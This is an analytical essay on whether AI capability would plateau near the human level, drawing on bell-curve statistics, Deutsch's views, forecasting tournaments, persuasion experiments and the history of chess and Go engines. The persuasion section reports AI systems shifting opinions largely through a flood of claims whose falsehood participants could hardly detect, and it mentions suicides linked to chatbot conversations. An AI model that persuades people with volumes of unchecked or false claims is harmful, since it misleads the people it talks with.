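Even the advantage in the first row of the table may have a drawback. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep models and compact abstractions partly because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without that limit might never need such abstractions and so might never learn to form them. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to give models at least some grasp of human abstractions, though they leave open whether that is enough.

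They mention one more advantage outside their list, which is that developers, or the systems themselves, can edit an AI's code and redesign its hardware quickly, whereas human genes change over many generations. This could improve quality more than anything in the table, but only if somebody knows what to change.

### The bell curve and the wall

The advantages of machines suggest that AI could surpass the best human minds, but they don't show by how much. Scott Alexander looks for evidence in the spread of human ability. He asks whether an AI could be more persuasive than the most charismatic person in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten about a scenario of very fast AI progress that he helped write. His argument is about charisma, but it applies to any ability that follows a bell curve.

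When Usain Bolt ran 100 metres in 9.58 seconds in 2009, no other man had ever run it in under 9.71. If nature had set a hard limit on running speed, say 15 miles an hour, many athletic people would reach it and tie for fastest. Alexander concludes that the fastest runner's speed depends on how many people there are in the world, and that some far larger population would contain someone faster.

A bell curve, or normal distribution, arises when many small independent influences add up, and the standard deviation measures its width. If an ability followed the curve exactly among 8 billion people, about 250,000 would be more than 4 standard deviations above the mean, about 2,300 more than 5, and about 8 more than 6. If there were instead a hard limit at 4 standard deviations, those 250,000 people would all be tied at the top.

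The expected score of the best person also follows from the curve. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact formula, which for the highest of *n* scores reduces to:

expected best = *n* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) φ(*x*) d*x*

Here φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at score *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the share of people who score below *x*. A particular person is the best with a score of *x* if they score *x*, which gives the factor φ(*x*), and the other *n* − 1 people all score less, which gives Φ(*x*) to the power *n* − 1. The factor *n* is there because any of the *n* people could be the best. The integral averages over all possible scores.

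| Population | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 8 million | 5.3 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 |
| 8 trillion | 7.4 |

For sample sizes *n* of up to 100 million, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the approximation (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)^4, which is 5.26 for a sample of 8 million.

If a country of 8 million people had never had contact with the rest of the world, its philosophers might take their cleverest citizen, at about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean, to mark the limit of thought. They would be wrong by more than one standard deviation, only because they had too few people to compare. We are in the same position, except that we have no larger population to check against.

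The absence of bunching rules out a limit only at levels that enough people would otherwise reach. In a population of 8 billion, the expected number of people above 7 standard deviations is about 0.01, so a limit there would cause no visible bunching. Alexander answers that it would be a crazy coincidence if the limit lay just beyond the best human, and he notes that the speed of light is about ten million times Bolt's best. But a runner's muscles and tendons would give out long before that speed, and even a cheetah is only two or three times as fast as Bolt. The room for improvement depends on which constraints we hold fixed, and we can't learn from the bell curve which to hold fixed for machines.

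A limit can also be gradual. Height roughly follows a bell curve, with no cluster of people at a maximum, yet each extra centimetre puts more strain on the heart and joints. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, reached 2.72 metres and needed leg braces to walk. Human intelligence could involve similar trade-offs, which would put us near what Chalmers calls a local peak, and the top scores would look the same as they do now. IQ scores can't show whether such a limit exists, because test makers convert the raw results to fit a bell curve whatever their original shape.

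Finally, a mind 10 standard deviations above the mean could be possible but extremely hard to build. Every person in the sample has the same basic kind of brain, so the curve describes variations on one design and doesn't show how to build a different one.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch believes that people have already reached the limit in the respect that matters most, which is what they can explain. In his view, thinking means creating explanations, and any being that can do this can, in principle, explain anything that has an explanation. He calls such beings universal explainers. On this view, a machine that could think would also be a universal explainer, so it could differ from us only in speed and memory.

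Deutsch divides the case into hardware and software in *David Deutsch*, a 2022 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The hardware half relies on a result from the theory of computation, that a small set of elementary operations is enough to make a computer universal. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch says that the brain is universal, so it could compute whatever an artificial mind computes.

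The software half concerns concepts that humans might never be able to grasp. The astronomer Martin Rees believes there may be some, just as apes cannot grasp quantum mechanics. Deutsch replies that if grasping such a concept needed special hardware, that hardware would still be a device that computes which signals to send to the rest of the brain, so we could build one and attach it. He proposes the same remedy for limits on speed and memory, because he thinks any technology that made machines think faster could make people think faster too.

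The result about universal computers is not in doubt, but it does not account for how long a computation takes. A person with a pencil could carry out the trillion arithmetic operations that a language model might perform to write one word, but at one operation a second, without sleep, that would take nearly 32,000 years. In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objects that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal, so for a finite brain a limit on quantity becomes a limit on what it can think. Another points out that a child in kindergarten could learn to perform every elementary operation of logic without having any idea why he was doing any of it. Deutsch needs people to be able to understand what a program computes, which is different from being able to run it. For that he relies on his theory of explanation, which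 is a philosophical conjecture.

Patel points to the differences between people. He cites a survey that placed 21 to 24% of Americans at the lowest level of literacy, at which people struggle to total a bank deposit slip, and asks whether those people could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch says yes, if they had acquired the right knowledge and culture. Apart from brain damage, he considers such differences to be software, which can change. He even guesses that one could install a human mind in an ape's brain, although he thinks doing so would be deeply wrong. Patel answers that people's test results correlate with measurable features of their brains and that identical twins raised apart score alike. Deutsch replies that correlations are everywhere and that nobody has identified the cause of these. Neither settles the question, but Deutsch has much to prove, because if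 hardware has even a small effect on what people manage to understand, better hardware might let a machine understand more than people do.

Patel also doubts that anyone can easily expand the speed and memory of a brain. Deutsch's view is weakest as a forecast on this point, because adding memory to a computer takes minutes and nobody knows how to do the equivalent for a person. Even if we learn how, a person with a machine's memory attached would be like Barak in his forklift, and the unaided mind would still be far behind.

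### Whether speed, memory and numbers would be enough

Even if Deutsch is right that machines can never exceed us in the kind of thought they are capable of, they might still achieve more than we do. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, and find it hard to deny that together they would amount to superintelligence.

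Their yardstick for ASI allows a tenth of the time that human experts would take, and we can calculate the labour this requires. If 20,000 experts spend ten years on a problem, they do 200,000 years of work. An expert-level AI system that thinks ten times as fast as a person, and works all 8,760 hours of the year instead of 2,000, does the work of about 44 experts. About 4,600 copies would therefore supply the same labour in one year.

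The sum assumes that the systems are experts. But a system need only match the median person to count as AGI, and a crowd of median people can't replace a mathematician by voting on a proof. They could study, though. A median person with a perfect memory and several centuries to learn mathematics might become a very good mathematician, or might never see what a gifted student sees in a week. The writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. Presumably it wouldn't, which suggests that speed doesn't make up for the lack of an essential ability.

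Deutsch's theory implies that people lack nothing essential, so a human-level machine would need only more speed and memory to reach the limits of thought. If he is wrong and there are kinds of understanding beyond ours, a ceiling at the human level loses its main philosophical support. Progress would stop near the human level only if minds at that level were limited in kind, extra time didn't help them, and no feasible design improved on them. This is possible, but neither side of the dispute proposes it or gives a reason to expect it.

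Large groups waste effort. Companies have layers of managers partly because one person can listen to only a few others. Genewein and colleagues think AI groups could need fewer layers, since an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee. They also report that today's groups of AI systems gain mostly from working in parallel, and much less from the specialisation that makes human organisations productive. They leave open how much a group of near-identical copies can gain from working together.

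### Limits that bind every mind

Physics limits how fast any mind can compute, but that limit appears to be far above the human brain. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. The brain's 20 watts would therefore allow nearly 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Estimates of the brain's processing run from roughly 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Even if the brain worked at the top of that range and erased a hundred bits in every operation, the physical limit would be almost 700 times higher than its rate of erasure, and a machine with a larger power supply could go further. This calculation does not show whether anyone can build hardware that comes close to the limit.

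Limits from computational complexity, the study of how much work problems require, would do more to narrow the gap between machines and people. For some problems, every known exact method takes about twice as long with each added item. On such a problem, a machine a million times faster than a person could handle only about 20 more items in the same time, because doubling 20 times multiplies the work by about a million. Genewein and colleagues point out that such results usually describe the worst case, and that approximate solutions often do well with a tiny fraction of the computation. A machine's advantage would then come more from better shortcuts than from speed.

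Logic imposes limits too. No program or person can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. Physical processes also take time. Greater intelligence wouldn't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years, and factories take time to build. Prediction gets harder the further ahead one looks, because small measurement errors grow, and Sotala concedes that this may restrict the advantage of even a superhuman mind. He adds that a limit on prediction doesn't imply that people are close to it. The best forecasters' lead over the other contestants suggests that most people, at least, are not. On some tasks, though, the best people may already be close to the limit.

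There is no known reason for any of the general limits to lie at the human level, so Genewein and colleagues think AI progress probably won't level off around there, at least if we count what groups of AI systems can do together. They expect diminishing returns, or limits on the growth of effective compute, to determine how far it gets. The case for a single system depends on better memory, pooled experience and redesign, and nobody has shown how much these improve thinking in general. Collectives would level off around the human level only if copies stayed expensive or large groups of them gained almost nothing by cooperating. These researchers work at a company that builds such systems, and they base their judgement on known advantages rather than a measurement. They accept that today's methods may soon reveal fundamental shortcomings, and that predictions of when progress will level off,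 and at what height, will remain uncertain.

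## Tasks that leave little room to beat people

The known physical limits on thinking are far above what the human brain can do, but people have already reached the limit on some particular tasks. In noughts and crosses, for example, two players who make no mistakes always draw, and a child can learn to play without mistakes in an afternoon. Even the most powerful computer could only draw against that child, but this would not show that computers had stopped improving.

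Chess turned out to leave programs a lot of room to surpass people. A program beat the world champion in 1997, and chess programs kept improving long afterwards. Nobody could have measured that room in advance by studying the champions.

The room to beat people also depends on what we measure. A careful accountant and a calculator get the same total for a column of figures, so the calculator cannot be more accurate, but it finishes almost instantly. A machine that only equals the best people in quality can still be thousands of times faster or cheaper.

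### Errors that nobody can remove

Some tasks depend partly on chance, which limits how well anyone can do. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability *f*. We count the event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and square the difference between that number and *f*. The Brier score is the average of these squared errors, and lower is better.

If the event's true probability is 0.7, a perfect forecaster says 0.7. Seven times in ten the event happens, and the squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. Three times in ten it doesn't, and the squared error is 0.7² = 0.49. The expected error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. For any true probability *p*:

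expected squared error = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the irreducible error, and (*f* − *p*)² is the error the forecaster adds. A person who forecasts 0.6 or 0.8 for this event has an expected error of 0.22, which a perfect machine would reduce by less than 5%. Even someone who knew nothing and said 0.5 would have an expected error of 0.25.

Outside invented examples, though, nobody knows *p*. A score of 0.22 would be poor if the true probability had been 0.95, because the minimum would then be just under 0.05. The minimum also depends on what a forecaster can find out. Suppose that half of the events with an apparent probability of 0.7 really have a probability of 0.9, the other half have 0.5, and an obscure statistic reveals which is which. A forecaster who knows the statistic has an expected error of 0.17, below the apparent minimum of 0.21. Error that looks irreducible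 to everyone who reads the newspapers may therefore be reducible with more time or data.

A small gain in score can also be worth a lot. If a betting market prices an event at 60 cents on the dollar and the event's true probability is 0.7, a bettor who knows this earns about 17% on average, even though the market's expected squared error is only 0.01 above the minimum.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

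The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generalize this point in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they think there are "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks" on which AI can "blow past human performance" as it does in chess. They believe that in many other areas irreducible error is high and people are already essentially at the limit.

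They reason that people's most notable handicap is speed. Chess rewards fast calculation, so a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the program. They argue that most work doesn't need such speed, and that where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and leave people in control of the whole.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They concede that the predictions are imprecise, because it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration or limited patience. They also don't say how large a lead would be meaningful.

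*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the idea that speed explains where machines beat people. It points out that predicting the shapes of proteins wasn't limited by speed, yet people had plateaued at about 40% accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90%. Those people were trained teams with computer programs, so this is close to the comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, although chance affects a protein's shape much less than it affects an election. The reply also objects more generally that people cannot tell from their own level of understanding how much of their error is irreducible, and the example of the obscure statistic supports this.

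The two sides also disagree about whom to compare with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people with AI's help. The LessWrong author replies that this is true by definition, just as Barak's claim was when he counted the driver and the forklift as one system. The two predictions are informative only if the "simple automated tools" don't include the AI system people are competing against.

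### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with five groups of human persuaders. The researchers, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

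| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The last row compares them only with the AI systems in the coaching experiment. Compared with those same systems, the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points before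 coaching, but their own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI systems moved opinion about one and a half times as far as the elite debaters did, and the best of 275 people was an estimated 4 points behind. This lead is clear, but it is much smaller than in chess, where even the world champion has no realistic chance against the best programs.

The AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to about the same length and delay, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it tied with the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

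These results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed seldom matters, since much of the AI's advantage in persuasion came from its speed. But they also suggest that the best debaters are about as good as current AI at using a given number of words. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters couldn't use prepared answers. A file of ready-made paragraphs, the kind of simple tool Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, might have narrowed the gap.

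The AI's lead also shrank with time. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points was small but statistically significant.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with the control group, participants gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but neither effect was detectable when participants received a new bonus about four and a half months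 later.

None of this evidence directly tests the prediction about self-interest. People lose nothing by changing a policy opinion in a survey, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier experiment, in which people could give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. *AI is not normal technology* cites suicides linked to conversations with chatbots, which are closer to the harm in question, but these cases include no comparison with a human persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that trained people are not at the limit of persuasion by text, at least among strangers and when little is at stake. It is unknown whether AI has a similar advantage over people in persuading someone to do themselves serious harm, and few ethical experiments could test this.

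### Forecasting

In forecasting, AI has caught up with the best people without clearly passing them. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has repeatedly compared a team of ten of its best human forecasters, called Pros, with a team of the best AI bots. The bots cannot see the Pros' answers. In the table, a score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

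| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analysed the spring season, in which the teams had 99 questions in common. The teams were almost level, but nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that only four Pros did so by the summer. In the spring, the bots did better than the Pros on questions with a numerical answer and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though each group of questions was small. This unevenness matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction because they wrote about geopolitical events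 such as elections, while the tournament also covers subjects such as business, sport and technology.

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The lead was narrow, and the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Shortly before the cup ended, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such tournaments are "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head competitions.

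ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. It had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from those. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares AI systems that keep improving with human predictions from 2024. The company has an interest in the matter, but the institute also says that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. The Metaculus results avoid this problem because people and bots answered the same questions in the same season. They also avoid a weakness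 of many earlier claims of parity, which relied on questions about past events whose answers could have leaked to the AI.

It would be unsurprising for the best people and the best machines to perform equally well if both were near the limit, but we can't infer from their scores that they are. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, gives the superforecasters' Brier score on ForecastBench as 0.081 in October 2025. If we ignore the benchmark's adjustment for difficult questions, that would be the lowest expected score possible for events with true probabilities of about 9% or 91%. If the true probabilities were 3% or 97%, the lowest expected score would be 0.029, and nearly two-thirds of the superforecasters' error would be removable.

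*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), published under a pseudonym, recalculates results for the ForecastBench questions on which forecasters could see a betting-market price. None of the people or AI systems reliably beat that price. The prices may already have reflected nearly everything anyone could know, or the forecasters may have relied on them too heavily. Some traders do better. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hindustan Times. But that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical AI trader can earn. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, had gained 6% on a $100,000 portfolio since June.

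AI's large advantage in forecasting is in cost and speed. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. People probably still forecast better on some questions. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that experts still consider AI worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Nobody has yet had time to test AI properly on forecasts several years ahead.

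AI's speed may eventually make its forecasts more accurate. De Neufville used to think that AI's weaker judgement would hold it back, but he now suspects that people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system worked through election results published in Amharic. Obscure sources like this can help forecasters avoid errors that seemed irreducible. De Neufville also notes that AI forecasters still can't read some web pages that people can, which suggests they have room to improve.

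If the bots now pull well ahead of the Pros, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about forecasting, at least for the kinds of question in the tournament. A score that stayed near zero would be harder to interpret. Both teams might have reached the limit set by chance, or the bots might have stopped improving for some other reason. The Pros might also be improving along with the bots, because human forecasters use AI too. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on the much older GPT-4 Turbo improved forecasting accuracy by 24 to 28%. Metaculus could test whether AI is helping the Pros keep up by adding a team of Pros who work without it.

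## How long machines take to pass from ordinary to expert human ability

On a task where machines can beat people, a machine still has to improve from an ordinary person's level to the best person's. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this gap is tiny for intelligence in general. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he draws intelligence as a line that has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and continues far to the right. He offers this in place of the everyday picture, which has the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He argues that the idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts and differ by minor genetic "engine tweaks" at most, so their designs are far closer to each other than the idiot's is to a chimpanzee's. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who saw the drawing in 2006, told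 him that Einstein belonged far to the right.

Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* uses hypothetical dates to illustrate what Yudkowsky's line could mean. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. Progress would then have to stall at a very precise moment to leave AI at the human level. But if the human range is wide, AI could spend decades within it while improving at a constant rate, and people might mistake that steady progress for a pause.

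### Grace's rocket cars

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, rejected the argument from similar brains in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some can do several hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow rocket car may only have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic can fix in an afternoon because the car already contains nearly all the design work a fast one needs. A hobbyist whose home-made car can't yet keep up with the slowest rocket car can't conclude that it will soon be as fast as the best, because it lacks that design work. Similarly, the smartest people may be "better instantiations of the same design" rather than better designs.

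Harmful mutations could produce such differences, because new ones appear in every generation and natural selection removes them gradually. People would therefore vary in ability whether the brain's design was easy or hard to improve, so their variation is weak evidence of how hard an engineer would find it. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI passed the dead-human level years ago and did not quickly reach the living-human level. When a commenter objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters, she answered that brains can look alike and still differ in important ways.

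Grace's argument removes one reason to expect a fast crossing, but it doesn't show that the crossing will be slow. The commenter who objected to the dead-brain comparison also suggested that computers might quickly become better examples of a single design. Grace answered that it would be strange for developers to have a good design and only broken examples of it. That was reasonable in 2015, but developers of language models have since made much of their progress by training broadly similar networks with more data and computing power. To that extent, they can improve a system without redesigning it, which the hobbyist with the home-made car cannot do.

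AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives some evidence that the human range is wide. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. AI Impacts cautions that learning and non-cognitive skills may explain part of such gaps.

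### Five measured crossings

In 2020, AI Impacts estimated when machines entered and left the human range on several tasks.

| Task | Machines match beginners | Machines match the best or near-best people | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft, a computer strategy game | 1998 | about 2019 | 21 |
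| Image recognition (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Chess has the best data because players have Elo ratings, which predict results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, then:

expected share of the points = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at a rating of 800 and the human record at 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. A 200-point lead gives the stronger player an expected score of about 76%, counting a draw as half a win. The starting date, 1957, is uncertain because it comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec that rates a program of that year at about 800 and cites no source. The end date is the year the program Rybka reached 2902, when the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. If IBM's Deep Blue was already the stronger player when it beat Kasparov in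 1997, the crossing took 40 years, but winning one match didn't prove that it was.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) measures the time from 1956 to 1994. In 1956, Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated on television a program that could easily beat novices. In 1994, the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew with pancreatic cancer. Chinook never beat him. AI Impacts found contradictions in its sources and calls the data somewhat unreliable.

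Early Go programs seldom played in human tournaments, so Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relied on informed guesses about their strength, including those of David Fotland, who wrote a leading program. She inferred the end date from two AlphaGo results. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, but a three-game match is a small sample. In October, a new version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Odds multiply under the Elo formula, so if the May version would have won only 11% of a long series against Ke, the October version would have been even with him (11/89 × 89/11 = 1). If the May version was any better than that, the October version was better than Ke.

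In the ImageNet test, a person or program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) compares machines with two human benchmarks. Five untrained people had a median error rate of 19%, and the better of two trained annotators had an error rate of 5.1%. AlexNet, a neural network, beat the untrained median in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and another network beat the trained annotator in 2015 with 4.5%. The crossing therefore took three years by these benchmarks, but it may have taken longer, because nobody labels photographs competitively from childhood, as people play chess, and the best possible human score is unknown.

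AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) uses the game's own computer opponent in 1998 as the starting point and a high professional level as the end point. The starting date may be too early, because the computer opponent had information that the game hides from human players.

Programs took decades to cross the human range in these games, which is strong evidence against the idea that AI passes through any human range almost instantly. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's claim about brains, because much of the gap between a beginner and a champion comes from practice. A narrower range is a fairer test. According to *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on a self-taught chess program, a serious but low-level tournament player has a rating of about 1800, and grandmasters start at 2500. The best programs for ordinary computers passed 1800 in 1985 and 2500 in 1999. They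 took about 21 years to get from the level of a serious amateur to that of the best human player, and seven to get from the level of the weakest grandmasters to that of the best.

In Go, the last stretch took even less time. Alexander recalls that no program had beaten a professional in an even game by September 2015, and that AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, four games to one in March 2016. Some of that improvement came from hardware. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that programs at an event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors for its match in October 2015.

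### Why the climb took so long

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's data, and he then looked for ways to reconcile the two. He doubts that harmful mutations are enough to do so. They explain why people differ, but he still expects the gap between a mouse and an average person to be immeasurably greater than the gap between that person and Einstein.

Alexander then considers whether human brains use hardware built for something else. In his analogy, a girl has a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft, a block-building game. She needs a calculator, so she builds one from blocks inside the game, and it does a couple of operations a second. Most people may play chess in this roundabout way, on a brain that evolved for moving through trees, while masters use more of its real power. This would explain why chess programs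 matched bad players so early and took so long to match good ones. But it doesn't explain driving, which relies on seeing and moving, the tasks the brain evolved to do. Yet in 2017 Alexander thought self-driving cars had stalled for a while between the worst human drivers and the best.

The cars had better reflexes than people but coped worse with ice or animals on the road, and their average ability fell somewhere within the human range. Perhaps, then, they were never at a single human level. Alexander finds it surprising that such averages would land in the human range so often. One of his readers explained a similar puzzle by saying that people only compare themselves with computers at tasks where either could win, which is why nobody holds contests in compiling spreadsheets.

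Alexander's last suggestion is that Hofstadter was right and the human range is immense. He invents a "Zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that reached 20 in five years and kept the same pace would need another 45 years to reach Einstein, more than 37 of them after passing the village idiot. In support, he cites a sample of 46 men whose brain volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. He says this difference of 450 is about the same as the difference between the smallest of these brains and a chimpanzee's, though by his own figures the latter is at least 550. He also admits that brain size is a very weak stand-in for intelligence. He adds that even a wide range might not delay AI for long, because if evolution made people so much cleverer than chimpanzees so quickly, intelligence may be easy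 to scale up once the basic design exists.

For chess there is a more ordinary explanation that has little to do with brains: the number of positions to search grows exponentially with how many moves ahead a program looks. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give the example of a game with ten possible moves at each turn, where looking four turns ahead means checking 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means checking a million. Across chess programs from 1957 to 2019, they found that ten times the computing power went with 242 more rating points.

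A beginner's rating of 800 is 2,082 points below Carlsen's 2882. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, closing that gap takes 8.6 tenfold increases, or about 400 million times as much computing power. The computing power that chess programs used grew by 38% a year, so its growth alone would have taken about 61 years to close the gap. At 3.75-fold a year, the rate implied by Genewein and colleagues' estimates for today's AI hardware and spending, it would have taken about 15 years. These figures are rough, because software improved over the same period and probably accounts for part of the 242 points. Still, they suggest that the time machines take to pass from beginner to expert level depends as much on the method, and on how fast its inputs grow, as on how much people differ in ability.

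### Whether progress slowed at the champion's level

We can't tell from the width of the human range whether machines slow down at the top of it. Chess is the best test because engines kept receiving ratings long after they passed the human champion. The Swedish Chess Computer Association played programs against one another on standard hardware and published the results until 2023. Its top rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to 2902 in 2006, or 58 points a year, and then to 3586 in 2023, or 40 points a year.

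On these figures, progress slowed by almost a third after engines passed the best person. Shorter periods give a less tidy picture.

| Period | Top rating, start and end | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1997 | 1631 to 2418 | 61 |
| 1997–2006 | 2418 to 2902 | 54 |
| 2006–2008 | 2902 to 3238 | 168 |
| 2008–2013 | 3238 to 3241 | 1 |
| 2013–2020 | 3241 to 3573 | 47 |
| 2020–2023 | 3573 to 3586 | 4 |

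Chess engines improved fastest just after they passed the human rating record. Their ratings then plateaued for five years, nearly 400 points above that record. Engines gained another 345 points after 2013, so the plateau was not the limit of computer chess.

Hardware changes explain part of this unevenness. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* attributes the jump in 2008 partly to a faster test computer and partly to a new version of Rybka. The top rating rose by 303 points that year, but the average program on the list gained about 120 points at the time, which leaves around 180 for Rybka. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* suggests that the jump may appear only in the Swedish list, but Grace had found large jumps in two other lists whose hardware hadn't changed.

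The effect of software is clearer in years when the association kept the same computer. On one machine, the top rating rose by 38 points a year from 2001 to 2007, and passed the human record during that time. It rose by 16 points a year on the next machine, from 2008 to 2016, and by 43 a year on the third, from 2017 to 2021. A decade after engines passed people, software was improving about as fast as it had been when they did.

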